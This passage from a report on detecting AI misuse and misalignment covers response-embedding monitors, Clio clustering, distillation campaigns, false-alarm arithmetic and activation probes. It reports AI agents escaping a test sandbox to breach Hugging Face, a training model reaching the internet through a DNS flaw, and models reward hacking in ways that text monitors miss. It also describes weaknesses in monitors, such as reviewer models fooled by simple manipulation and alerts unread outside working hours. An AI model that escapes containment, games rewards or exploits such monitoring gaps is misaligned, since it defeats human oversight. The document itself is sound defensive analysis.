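4. Further rounds of k-means and prompting arrange thousands of clusters into a hierarchy.
5. Analysts explore the clusters on a map, which they can colour by features such as growth or the share of refusals.

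Clio embeds descriptions of conversations rather than raw responses, so its results are only indirect evidence about response embeddings. Descriptions help find coordinated abuse because they remove differences in wording and can be limited to the attribute being studied, but they also leave out evidence. A description of the requested task could be the same whether Claude helped or refused, and descriptions would probably omit a wrong payment recipient. The model that writes the descriptions can also misread slang or invent details.

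To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Artificial conversations written to fit a category are probably easier to sort than real ones, and the test doesn't measure how much abuse Clio finds.

A run on 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81. At that rate, processing a million conversations daily would cost about $490 a day. That is far more than embedding the responses alone would cost, but a large provider could still afford it.

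### Clio's privacy measures

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that describes each conversation leaves out private information, which also keeps it out of the vectors. The system discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. The model that summarises each cluster has instructions to omit private details, and another model reads the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains them. Private information includes anything that could identify a small group, such as a business with 15 employees.

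In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, none of Clio's final clusters contained private information. But Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that aims to extract private information from Clio's output. The paper gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum cluster size. Such a minimum protects a person only if the other conversations in the cluster are genuine, and someone with many accounts could try to create those conversations.

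Anthropic turns off the size limits and the final audit when it uses Clio for safety investigations. A minimum number of accounts could hide a small group of attackers, and investigators need to know which accounts to examine. Only a few authorised staff can view the results, which can identify accounts.

### The abuse that Clio found

Tamkin and colleagues report three cases from live traffic. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to obtain sexually explicit role-play. In the third, a few accounts with a large amount of traffic turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

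According to the paper, several of these attempts used formats that would have evaded simple text matching. That supports grouping by meaning, although the paper doesn't compare Clio with a text search on the same cases. People read the flagged conversations before making final decisions, and Anthropic says it takes no automatic action based only on a cluster.

Anthropic also used Clio when it didn't know what to look for. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, then clustered conversations in which Claude had done so. Before the US elections that year, it did the same with conversations about politics. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning that its rules prohibit, such as writing campaign material.

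The clusters also helped check the company's safety classifiers. A model rated conversations for concerning content, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers flagged. The correlation was 0.71. Analysts could look for patterns in the clusters where the two measures disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged groups of job applications and security-related programming questions, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A security team could compare an embedding monitor with its other detectors in the same way.

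The paper doesn't report recall for abuse, so the number of coordinated networks Clio missed is unknown. Clio isn't suited to detecting single incidents, because a lone example of extreme misuse doesn't form a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that failing to find misuse with Clio doesn't prove there was none.

### Detecting model extraction

Grouping is well suited to detecting model extraction because the evidence is in the responses taken together. AI companies usually call extraction "distillation", which is also the name of the legitimate technique of training one model on another's output.

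Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes campaigns totalling over 16 million exchanges to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The company's September 2026 report attributes a larger campaign to Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Lawfare reports that an earlier letter from Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges by Alibaba between 22 April and 5 June.

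OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which is valuable for training. OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that used the same extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI then found related prompts across a larger group. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published their own warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

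| Account | Scale | Signals or patterns described |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | About 24,000 accounts | Internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods, synchronised timing, repeated prompts |
| Anthropic, September, on Alibaba | Over 3,500 accounts at the daily peak | A fixed prompt added to every request |
| The Tribune, on OpenAI | Over 15,000 users | Related patterns in prompts |
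| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | Several companies and providers | Heavy use relative to the subscription, new accounts at maximum use immediately, traffic on the scale of a large business |

None of these signals requires embeddings, and Anthropic's February post doesn't mention embeddings. It refers to classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" without explaining how they represent text. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, similarly lists classifiers, API protections and investigations of coordinated attempts. These systems could use embeddings internally, but that is a guess.

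Looking across accounts helps because extraction can be hard to spot in a single one. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily produce. One proxy service managed more than 20,000 accounts and mixed extraction requests with those of unrelated customers. Averaging the embeddings for each account would blur the two kinds of request, but clustering individual requests could separate them.

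Embeddings could help most when attackers reword their prompts, because a cluster could include rewordings that nobody had thought to search for. Anthropic saw variations of one prompt arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Content can also stay similar when the account details change. When Anthropic banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another, and stored examples of the old requests might have helped to recognise it there.

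Response embeddings would probably help less than prompt embeddings in grouping accounts. Alibaba's fixed prompt made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. The responses shared this format but covered software engineering and many other tasks, and embeddings mostly reflect the task. Searching for the tags would be simpler and more precise than comparing embeddings. A monitor could use the average cosine similarity between an account's responses to measure how narrow they are, but a legitimate support assistant would also score high.

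Text alone also can't establish who is behind a campaign. Anthropic relied on internet addresses, metadata and information from other companies to name the developers. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. OpenAI was unsure whether all the operators it saw were working together. It acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

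### The path of a session

The responses in one session form a path through the embedding space. A monitor can measure each step and the total distance from the start, and check whether the path approaches a known incident. The conversation from Zhang and colleagues begins as a creative-writing game and ends with a request for an attack script. In an invented version of it, each response moves 25 degrees further from the first, towards a past incident 90 degrees from the first response.

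| Response | Cosine with previous | Cosine with first | Cosine with past incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening of a heist story | – | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A thief studies a company's computers | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| The thief describes an attack on a database | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| A Python script that tests the attack | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A rule that looks only for sudden jumps would miss this, since every step has the same high similarity. Distance from the first response does reveal the movement, but ordinary conversations also change subject. The ratio of the direct angle to the total angle travelled can separate steady movement from wandering:

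$$r = \frac{\theta(x_1, x_T)}{\sum_{t=2}^{T} \theta(x_{t-1}, x_t)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between two vectors. The ratio is 1 in the example and close to 0 for a conversation that returns to where it began. A good tutorial also moves steadily in one direction, so a high ratio is suspicious only if the path leads somewhere the application shouldn't go. The last column of the table is therefore the most useful, but it requires an example of a similar incident.

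Agents need a different comparison. An agent may write a plan, then a database query, then an email, and the large jumps between them are normal. A monitor could assign each step to a cluster and learn from harmless sessions how often one cluster follows another. The average surprise of a session is then

$$S = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \log_2 P(c_t \mid c_{t-1})$$

where $c_t$ is the cluster of step $t$. If a support agent follows "read the customer's ticket" with "search the help pages" half the time, that step adds 1 bit to the sum. If it follows it with "read a file of passwords" once in 1,000 sessions, that step adds about 10 bits. The monitor should also record the most surprising step, because a long session could hide a single bad one in the average.

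There is little evidence for session paths. Zhang and colleagues define response manipulation as the gradual distortion of outputs over several steps, which a path should reveal, but their signal for it uses hidden states and is untested. Qiu and Li's replay of TomGibbs conversations comes closer to a test, although it embedded only users' turns from a laboratory dataset. Its false alarms are a bad sign for monitors that run after every turn. Neither study shows how well response embeddings would work on agents that call tools.

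An attacker can also break the path by starting a new session. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A monitor that scored each session separately would have to recognise the attack from only part of it.

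### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In November 2026, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which looks for misuse across many requests. EFS grew out of a dispute over storing customer data. Under an arrangement called zero data retention, Anthropic had analysed many business customers' prompts and responses and then discarded them, but it began keeping them for 30 days for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks, sessions and accounts, so a monitor needs stored data to connect them.

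Requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, 2026). Many banks and other regulated companies accepted this argument for examining requests together but couldn't let another company store their data.

EFS lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. According to Metz's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, and Anthropic's software occasionally runs 15-minute scans of the stored data. The scans look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber weapons, and for agents that go beyond what their users intended.

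When the software finds a possible problem, it creates a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the case includes the harm category, the case's status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or responses. Anthropic receives an alert but can't see the text. The customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

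Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor Help Net Security's account of the beta mentions embeddings. EFS might group requests using embeddings, language models that read the text, or account data. The announcement gives no recall or false positive rate. EFS is therefore evidence that a major provider considers monitoring across requests worth deploying, but not that response embeddings work for such monitoring.

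Separate storage may also make some attacks harder to find. If someone spreads an operation over stolen accounts at several companies, each company's logs contain only part of it, and Anthropic can't read the transcripts to compare them. Spreading requests over time can have a similar effect. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much traffic EFS analyses together, but if it analysed the full 30 days, each window would contain only about ten of 20 requests made three days apart. If the requests were five weeks apart, no window would contain more than one.

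## False alarms, human review and other monitors

Anomaly scores, comparisons with past incidents, drift tests and clusters all produce alerts, and a person usually has to decide which alerts are real. If incidents are rare, most alerts can be false even when the monitor is accurate. Reviewers' time therefore limits how sensitive the monitor can be.

### From a score to a confirmed incident

A typical process has five steps:

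1. The monitor raises an alert when a score crosses the threshold.
2. Software merges alerts that belong to the same session or account.
3. A slower monitor checks each case and closes those it judges harmless.
4. An analyst reads the remaining cases, along with the prompts, the tool logs and the user's permissions.
5. The analyst confirms an incident, closes the case as legitimate or asks for more information.

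The data company Snowflake gives reviewers of its agent monitor the same three choices. Reviewers must record a reason for each decision, and nobody can alter the record.

A response embedding is little help in the final decision about whether a response is part of a security incident. If a coding assistant writes the same network scanner for a hired security tester and for an intruder, the two responses have identical embeddings. The tester's signed contract distinguishes the two cases, but it isn't in either response.

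### Why most alerts are false when incidents are rare

Suppose a service produces a million responses a day, 100 of which belong to incidents, and its monitor has a recall of 85% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Incident | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 9,999 | 10,084 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 989,901 | 989,916 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 85 of the 10,084 alerts are real, so precision is 0.84%. An analyst would read about 118 harmless responses for each incident. At five minutes per alert, reviewing the day's alerts would take 840 hours, which is an eight-hour day for 105 people.

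If $\pi$ is the share of responses that belong to incidents, $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Better recall hardly improves precision. Even a monitor that caught all 100 incidents would have a precision of only 0.99%. Reducing the false positive rate helps much more, as the table shows for a recall of 85%.

| False positive rate | False alerts per day | Precision |
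|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.84% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7.8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 46% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 89% |

Most laboratory tests are too small to show whether a monitor could reach the lower rates. Zanbaghi and colleagues, for example, had 20 harmless examples. Researchers would need about 30,000 independent ones, with no false alarms, to establish with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.01%.

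Accuracy is also a poor measure of a monitor's usefulness. Snowflake mentions 98.2% accuracy in connection with fast decision models, but a monitor that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate in this example.

### Ways to reduce the review load

A language model can screen the flagged responses before a person reads them. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 2% of the false ones, about 77 real and 200 false alerts remain. Precision rises to 28%, and overall recall falls from 85% to about 77%.

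The improvement depends on the two monitors making different mistakes, and training pages about phishing might confuse both. If the reader kept 20% of the false alerts instead of 2%, 2,000 would remain and precision would be only 3.7%. An operator should therefore test the reader on responses that the first monitor has flagged, because it could perform much better on ordinary traffic.

Grouping alerts by session can also help. Suppose every session has ten responses, and the 100 incident responses are in 20 sessions with five in each. If alerts are independent, the average results are:

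| Alerts needed to flag a session | Incident sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 9,560 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 20 | 427 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 19.5 | 11 | 63% |

In practice, false alarms tend to occur together, because a harmless session on an unusual subject can trigger repeated alerts. In the extreme case where every false alert came from a session with ten of them, there would be about 1,000 such sessions, and a rule requiring three alerts would have a precision of 2%. The rule would also miss almost every incident that consisted of one bad response in an otherwise harmless session, such as an unauthorised payment, so an operator would still need separate rules for severe actions.

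A fixed review budget limits recall. If staff can read 200 alerts a day and choose them at random from the 10,084, they will find 1.7 incidents on average. Reading the 200 highest-scoring responses should work better. If 40 of them were real incidents, precision would be 20%, but the team would have found only 40% of the day's incidents. The monitor would have flagged 85%, but nobody would have read most of those correct alerts.

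Random checks by people can help find common failures, but they are nearly useless for estimating recall on rare ones. If the team used part of its budget to have staff read 20 unflagged responses at random, the chance of seeing any of the 15 missed incidents would be about 0.03%.

### Snowflake's review of 610 sessions

Snowflake has published results from its review of alerts from its agent monitor. The monitor analyses the order of messages, tool calls and results in a session rather than response embeddings, so the figures are evidence only about the amount of review work. The sessions came from a snapshot of internal company data.

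| Reviewers' decision | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

The reviewers examined about 29 sessions for each confirmed case. If all 28 unresolved sessions were real detections, precision would still be only 8%. Snowflake warns against treating the results as production accuracy, because the detector selected the sessions and the review criteria were conservative. The figures also don't measure recall, since they cover only flagged sessions.

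Most of the false alarms were legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that the technique involved and the model's confidence were no substitute for knowing the context. An embedding monitor would probably have trouble with the same sessions, because attacking and defending a system involve much of the same vocabulary.

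A second post from Snowflake suggests that adding context can greatly reduce false alarms. In the system it describes, a lightweight model screens sessions and a stronger model assesses the flagged ones using information such as the user's role and authorised tasks. Snowflake tested the system for three weeks on about 6,000 sessions from staff whose job was to attack the company's systems. It initially found risky activity by every participant, but raised no alerts after taking their authorisation into account. The absence of alerts is a good result only if none of the testers exceeded their authority.

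In a separate trial on about 12,000 sessions from engineering staff, the system flagged three people. One case was a real incident in which an agent had terminated a process for all users of a cloud workspace. The other two were false alarms, caused by ordinary software development that looked like network scanning. Snowflake now runs the system on about 18,000 internal sessions a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them. That is at most about 36 sessions a day, which a small team could review.

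Snowflake also had three reasoning models check every session, including those its system had judged harmless, and sent disagreements to human reviewers. This is a more practical way to look for missed incidents than having people check random sessions, but it would not find incidents that all three models miss. The post does not give a recall figure.

### Four kinds of monitor

Response embeddings compete with three other ways to find suspicious responses.

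| Monitor | Access needed | Running cost | New kinds of incident | Explanation for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response embeddings | Response text | Very low | Can flag an unusual subject without past examples | Similar past responses |
| Activation monitoring | The monitored model's hidden states | Very low | Depends on how well the learned signal generalises | Usually only a score |
| Trained safety classifier | Response text, usually with the prompt | Low to high, depending on its size | Weak outside the categories in its training data | A category, such as "malware" |
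| Language model that reads transcripts | Session text, preferably with tool logs and permissions | Usually highest | Can apply a written policy to unfamiliar cases | A written reason that refers to the evidence |

*AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) compares the costs of fine-tuned language models and activation probes as monitors. A fine-tuned language model can detect jailbreaks well, but one about as capable as the monitored model can double the cost of running a service. Activation probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states, add almost nothing to that cost because the monitored model has already computed those states. A company that runs its own model therefore saves little by choosing embeddings over probes, so embeddings mainly suit companies that rent a closed model.

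A reader model's explanation can save an analyst time, but it may be wrong. An attacker can also put instructions to the reader model in the text it checks. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found that very basic manipulation attempts fooled the monitors. An embedding model doesn't follow instructions in the text, but an attacker can still choose wording that produces an ordinary vector.

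### Tests of activation monitoring

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, trained classifiers on the hidden states of four open models. They first compared average activations on normal and abnormal examples to find the layers where the two differed most. They then trained three small neural networks, one each to detect jailbreaks, backdoors and hallucinations.

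All the data came from laboratory datasets. For jailbreaks and backdoors, the method used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of its response. To test hallucination detection, Zhou and colleagues added correct and incorrect answers from existing datasets to the questions.

The simpler version of the detector counts how many neurons are active in each chosen layer. Its average accuracy was 97.4% for jailbreaks, 92.0% for backdoors and 82.7% for hallucinations. A fuller version that uses the activation values reached at least 99% on backdoors in every model. On hallucinations, it averaged between 88% and 92% depending on the model, but only 68% on TruthfulQA. The other three hallucination datasets included background facts that the wrong answers contradicted, which probably made those answers easier to detect.

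The backdoor results are less impressive than they look because the classifier's training examples contained the same triggers as the test ("BadMagic" for one backdoor and "Discussing OpenAI" for the other). An operator who already knew the trigger could search prompts for it. The main jailbreak tests also used the same attack methods for training and testing, so their high scores don't show how well the classifier would detect a new method.

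The false positive rate is uncertain too. With a quarter of the layers, the fuller version flagged between 0% and 1.7% of 100 harmless test prompts, depending on the model. Such a small test can't distinguish a rate of 0.01%, which might be manageable in a large service, from a rate of 1%. More encouragingly, the efficient setting added about 5% to processing time, and less than 2% for the largest model.

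Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) used probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended, for example by copying a solution from an answer key. Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inside of AI models, measured reward hacking in 50% to 96% of task attempts by three open models on three benchmarks. It found an internal signal for this behaviour by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples.

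Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases missed by language models that read the monitored model's written reasoning, and that the probes worked well on data outside their training set. This is useful evidence that hidden states can reveal misconduct that the text conceals, though it comes from the method's developer and concerns benchmark tasks.

Reward hacking was also far more common in these tests than security incidents are in most services. A monitor with 85% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 98.8% if half of all attempts were hacks, but only 0.84% if one response in 10,000 belonged to an incident. A probe that works well on benchmarks could therefore overwhelm reviewers with false alarms in a customer-facing service.

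### OpenAI's four layers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test was an internal cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists four layers followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI describe the signals each layer uses.

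| Layer | Signal |
|---|---|
| Activation probes | The monitored model's hidden states |
| Model-based reviewer | The recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use |
| Investigative agent | The agent's wider history, with the option of running code to examine evidence |
| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | Transcripts compared with network logs and other records |

These signals don't include response embeddings, but the system still follows the pattern in which a filter that uses little compute selects cases for a monitor that uses more. OpenAI sets the probes to catch as many cases as possible and accepts more false alarms.

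According to Diario TI, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag, because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. In the earlier example with 15 missed incidents a day, a 5% sample would include at least one of them on about 54% of days. Lower sampling rates would do so much less often. According to Diario TI's comparison of the three companies, Anthropic reviewed some internal traffic at a rate of 0.2%, and the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations fell within that traffic.

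OpenAI sends its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, straight to the reviewer model without screening them with the probes first, according to NDTV Profit. This suggests that a developer may prefer to skip the low-compute filter when the possible harm is great enough.

When OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity, the new monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI ran this test itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has been published. In a live incident in September, a model in training exploited a DNS misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI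 safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Such a fast response requires someone on duty. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's alerts reach staff only during working hours, except for its most advanced training runs, and that alerts are switched off for internal Codex traffic. A monitor can therefore detect an incident within minutes on a Friday evening, but staff may not examine it until Monday.

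### Direct comparisons

No published study appears to have tested all four kinds of monitor on the same responses. None appears to have directly compared response embeddings with activation monitoring on the same security incidents either.

Akpinar and colleagues came closest to comparing embeddings with a reader model on security incidents, but they mostly studied psychological harm. Qiu and Li compared embeddings with a trained safety classifier, but mostly on prompts.

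Zhou and colleagues compared their hidden-state detector with Lynx, a language model designed to detect hallucinations. On a set of logic-based questions, Lynx was 71% accurate and the fuller version of their detector was nearly perfect. But they had trained the detector on 400 questions from that dataset, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and used Lynx without further training. The result therefore doesn't establish that detectors using hidden states are generally better than those that read the text.

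These gaps matter because a monitor's score depends heavily on its test data. A probe tested on obvious jailbreaks may score higher than an embedding monitor tested on subtle data leaks, even if the probe would do worse on those leaks.

### Whether an embedding filter is worth adding

The main argument for using embeddings as a first filter is that having a model read every response costs much more. Suppose a reader model costs $0.50 per million tokens and needs 1,000 tokens to check a response with its prompt. Reading a million responses a day would cost $500 daily. Embedding them would cost $30 at the 2023 price, and reading the 10,084 flagged responses would add about $5.

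The table compares three systems, assuming their errors are independent. As before, the reader flags 90% of incidents and 2% of harmless responses. A stronger reader, which costs ten times as much, keeps 95% of the real alerts it receives and 1% of the false ones.

| System | Incidents flagged | False alerts | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding filter, then reader | 76.5 | 200 | $35 |
| Reader alone | 90 | 19,998 | $500 |
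| Reader, then stronger reader | 85.5 | 200 | $600 |

The reader alone would produce too many false alerts, so the filter is useful for reducing them as well as for saving money. The system with two readers produces no more false alerts than the filtered one and flags nine more incidents a day. It costs $565 more a day, or about $63 for each extra incident. Many security teams would pay that to catch a serious incident, such as the theft of a customer file, but few would pay it to catch a minor one, such as a rude poem.

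The case for the filter weakens further if embeddings catch fewer incidents. A recall of 85% is optimistic for small edits such as changed payment recipients or disabled security checks. If the filter caught only half the incidents, the filtered system would flag 45 incidents, and each extra incident caught by using two readers would cost about $14.

Some companies already find large-scale reading affordable. In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor based on GPT-5.4 Thinking that examined internal coding agents' tool use and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to human reviewers, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks* puts the volume at tens of millions of interactions. However, OpenAI runs its own models, and a company that pays a provider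 for every token may find this too expensive.

The case for embeddings is stronger in investigations. Suppose staff confirm a new kind of phishing email and want to know whether the assistant wrote similar ones in the past 90 days. At the prices above, having the reader check all 90 million responses would cost $45,000. If the company has already stored the embeddings, it can search for the closest 1,000 responses and have the reader check those for about 50 cents. The search could miss emails with different wording or purposes, but it would help investigators start quickly. False matches also do less harm here, because an analyst can stop reading when the results are no longer relevant.

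Clustering can speed up the review of alerts. If a new product causes 3,000 apparent false alarms with similar responses, an analyst can examine them as a group instead of one by one. But closing the whole group after a quick look would be risky. If it contained ten real incidents, an analyst who read 20 responses at random would have about a 94% chance of seeing none of them.
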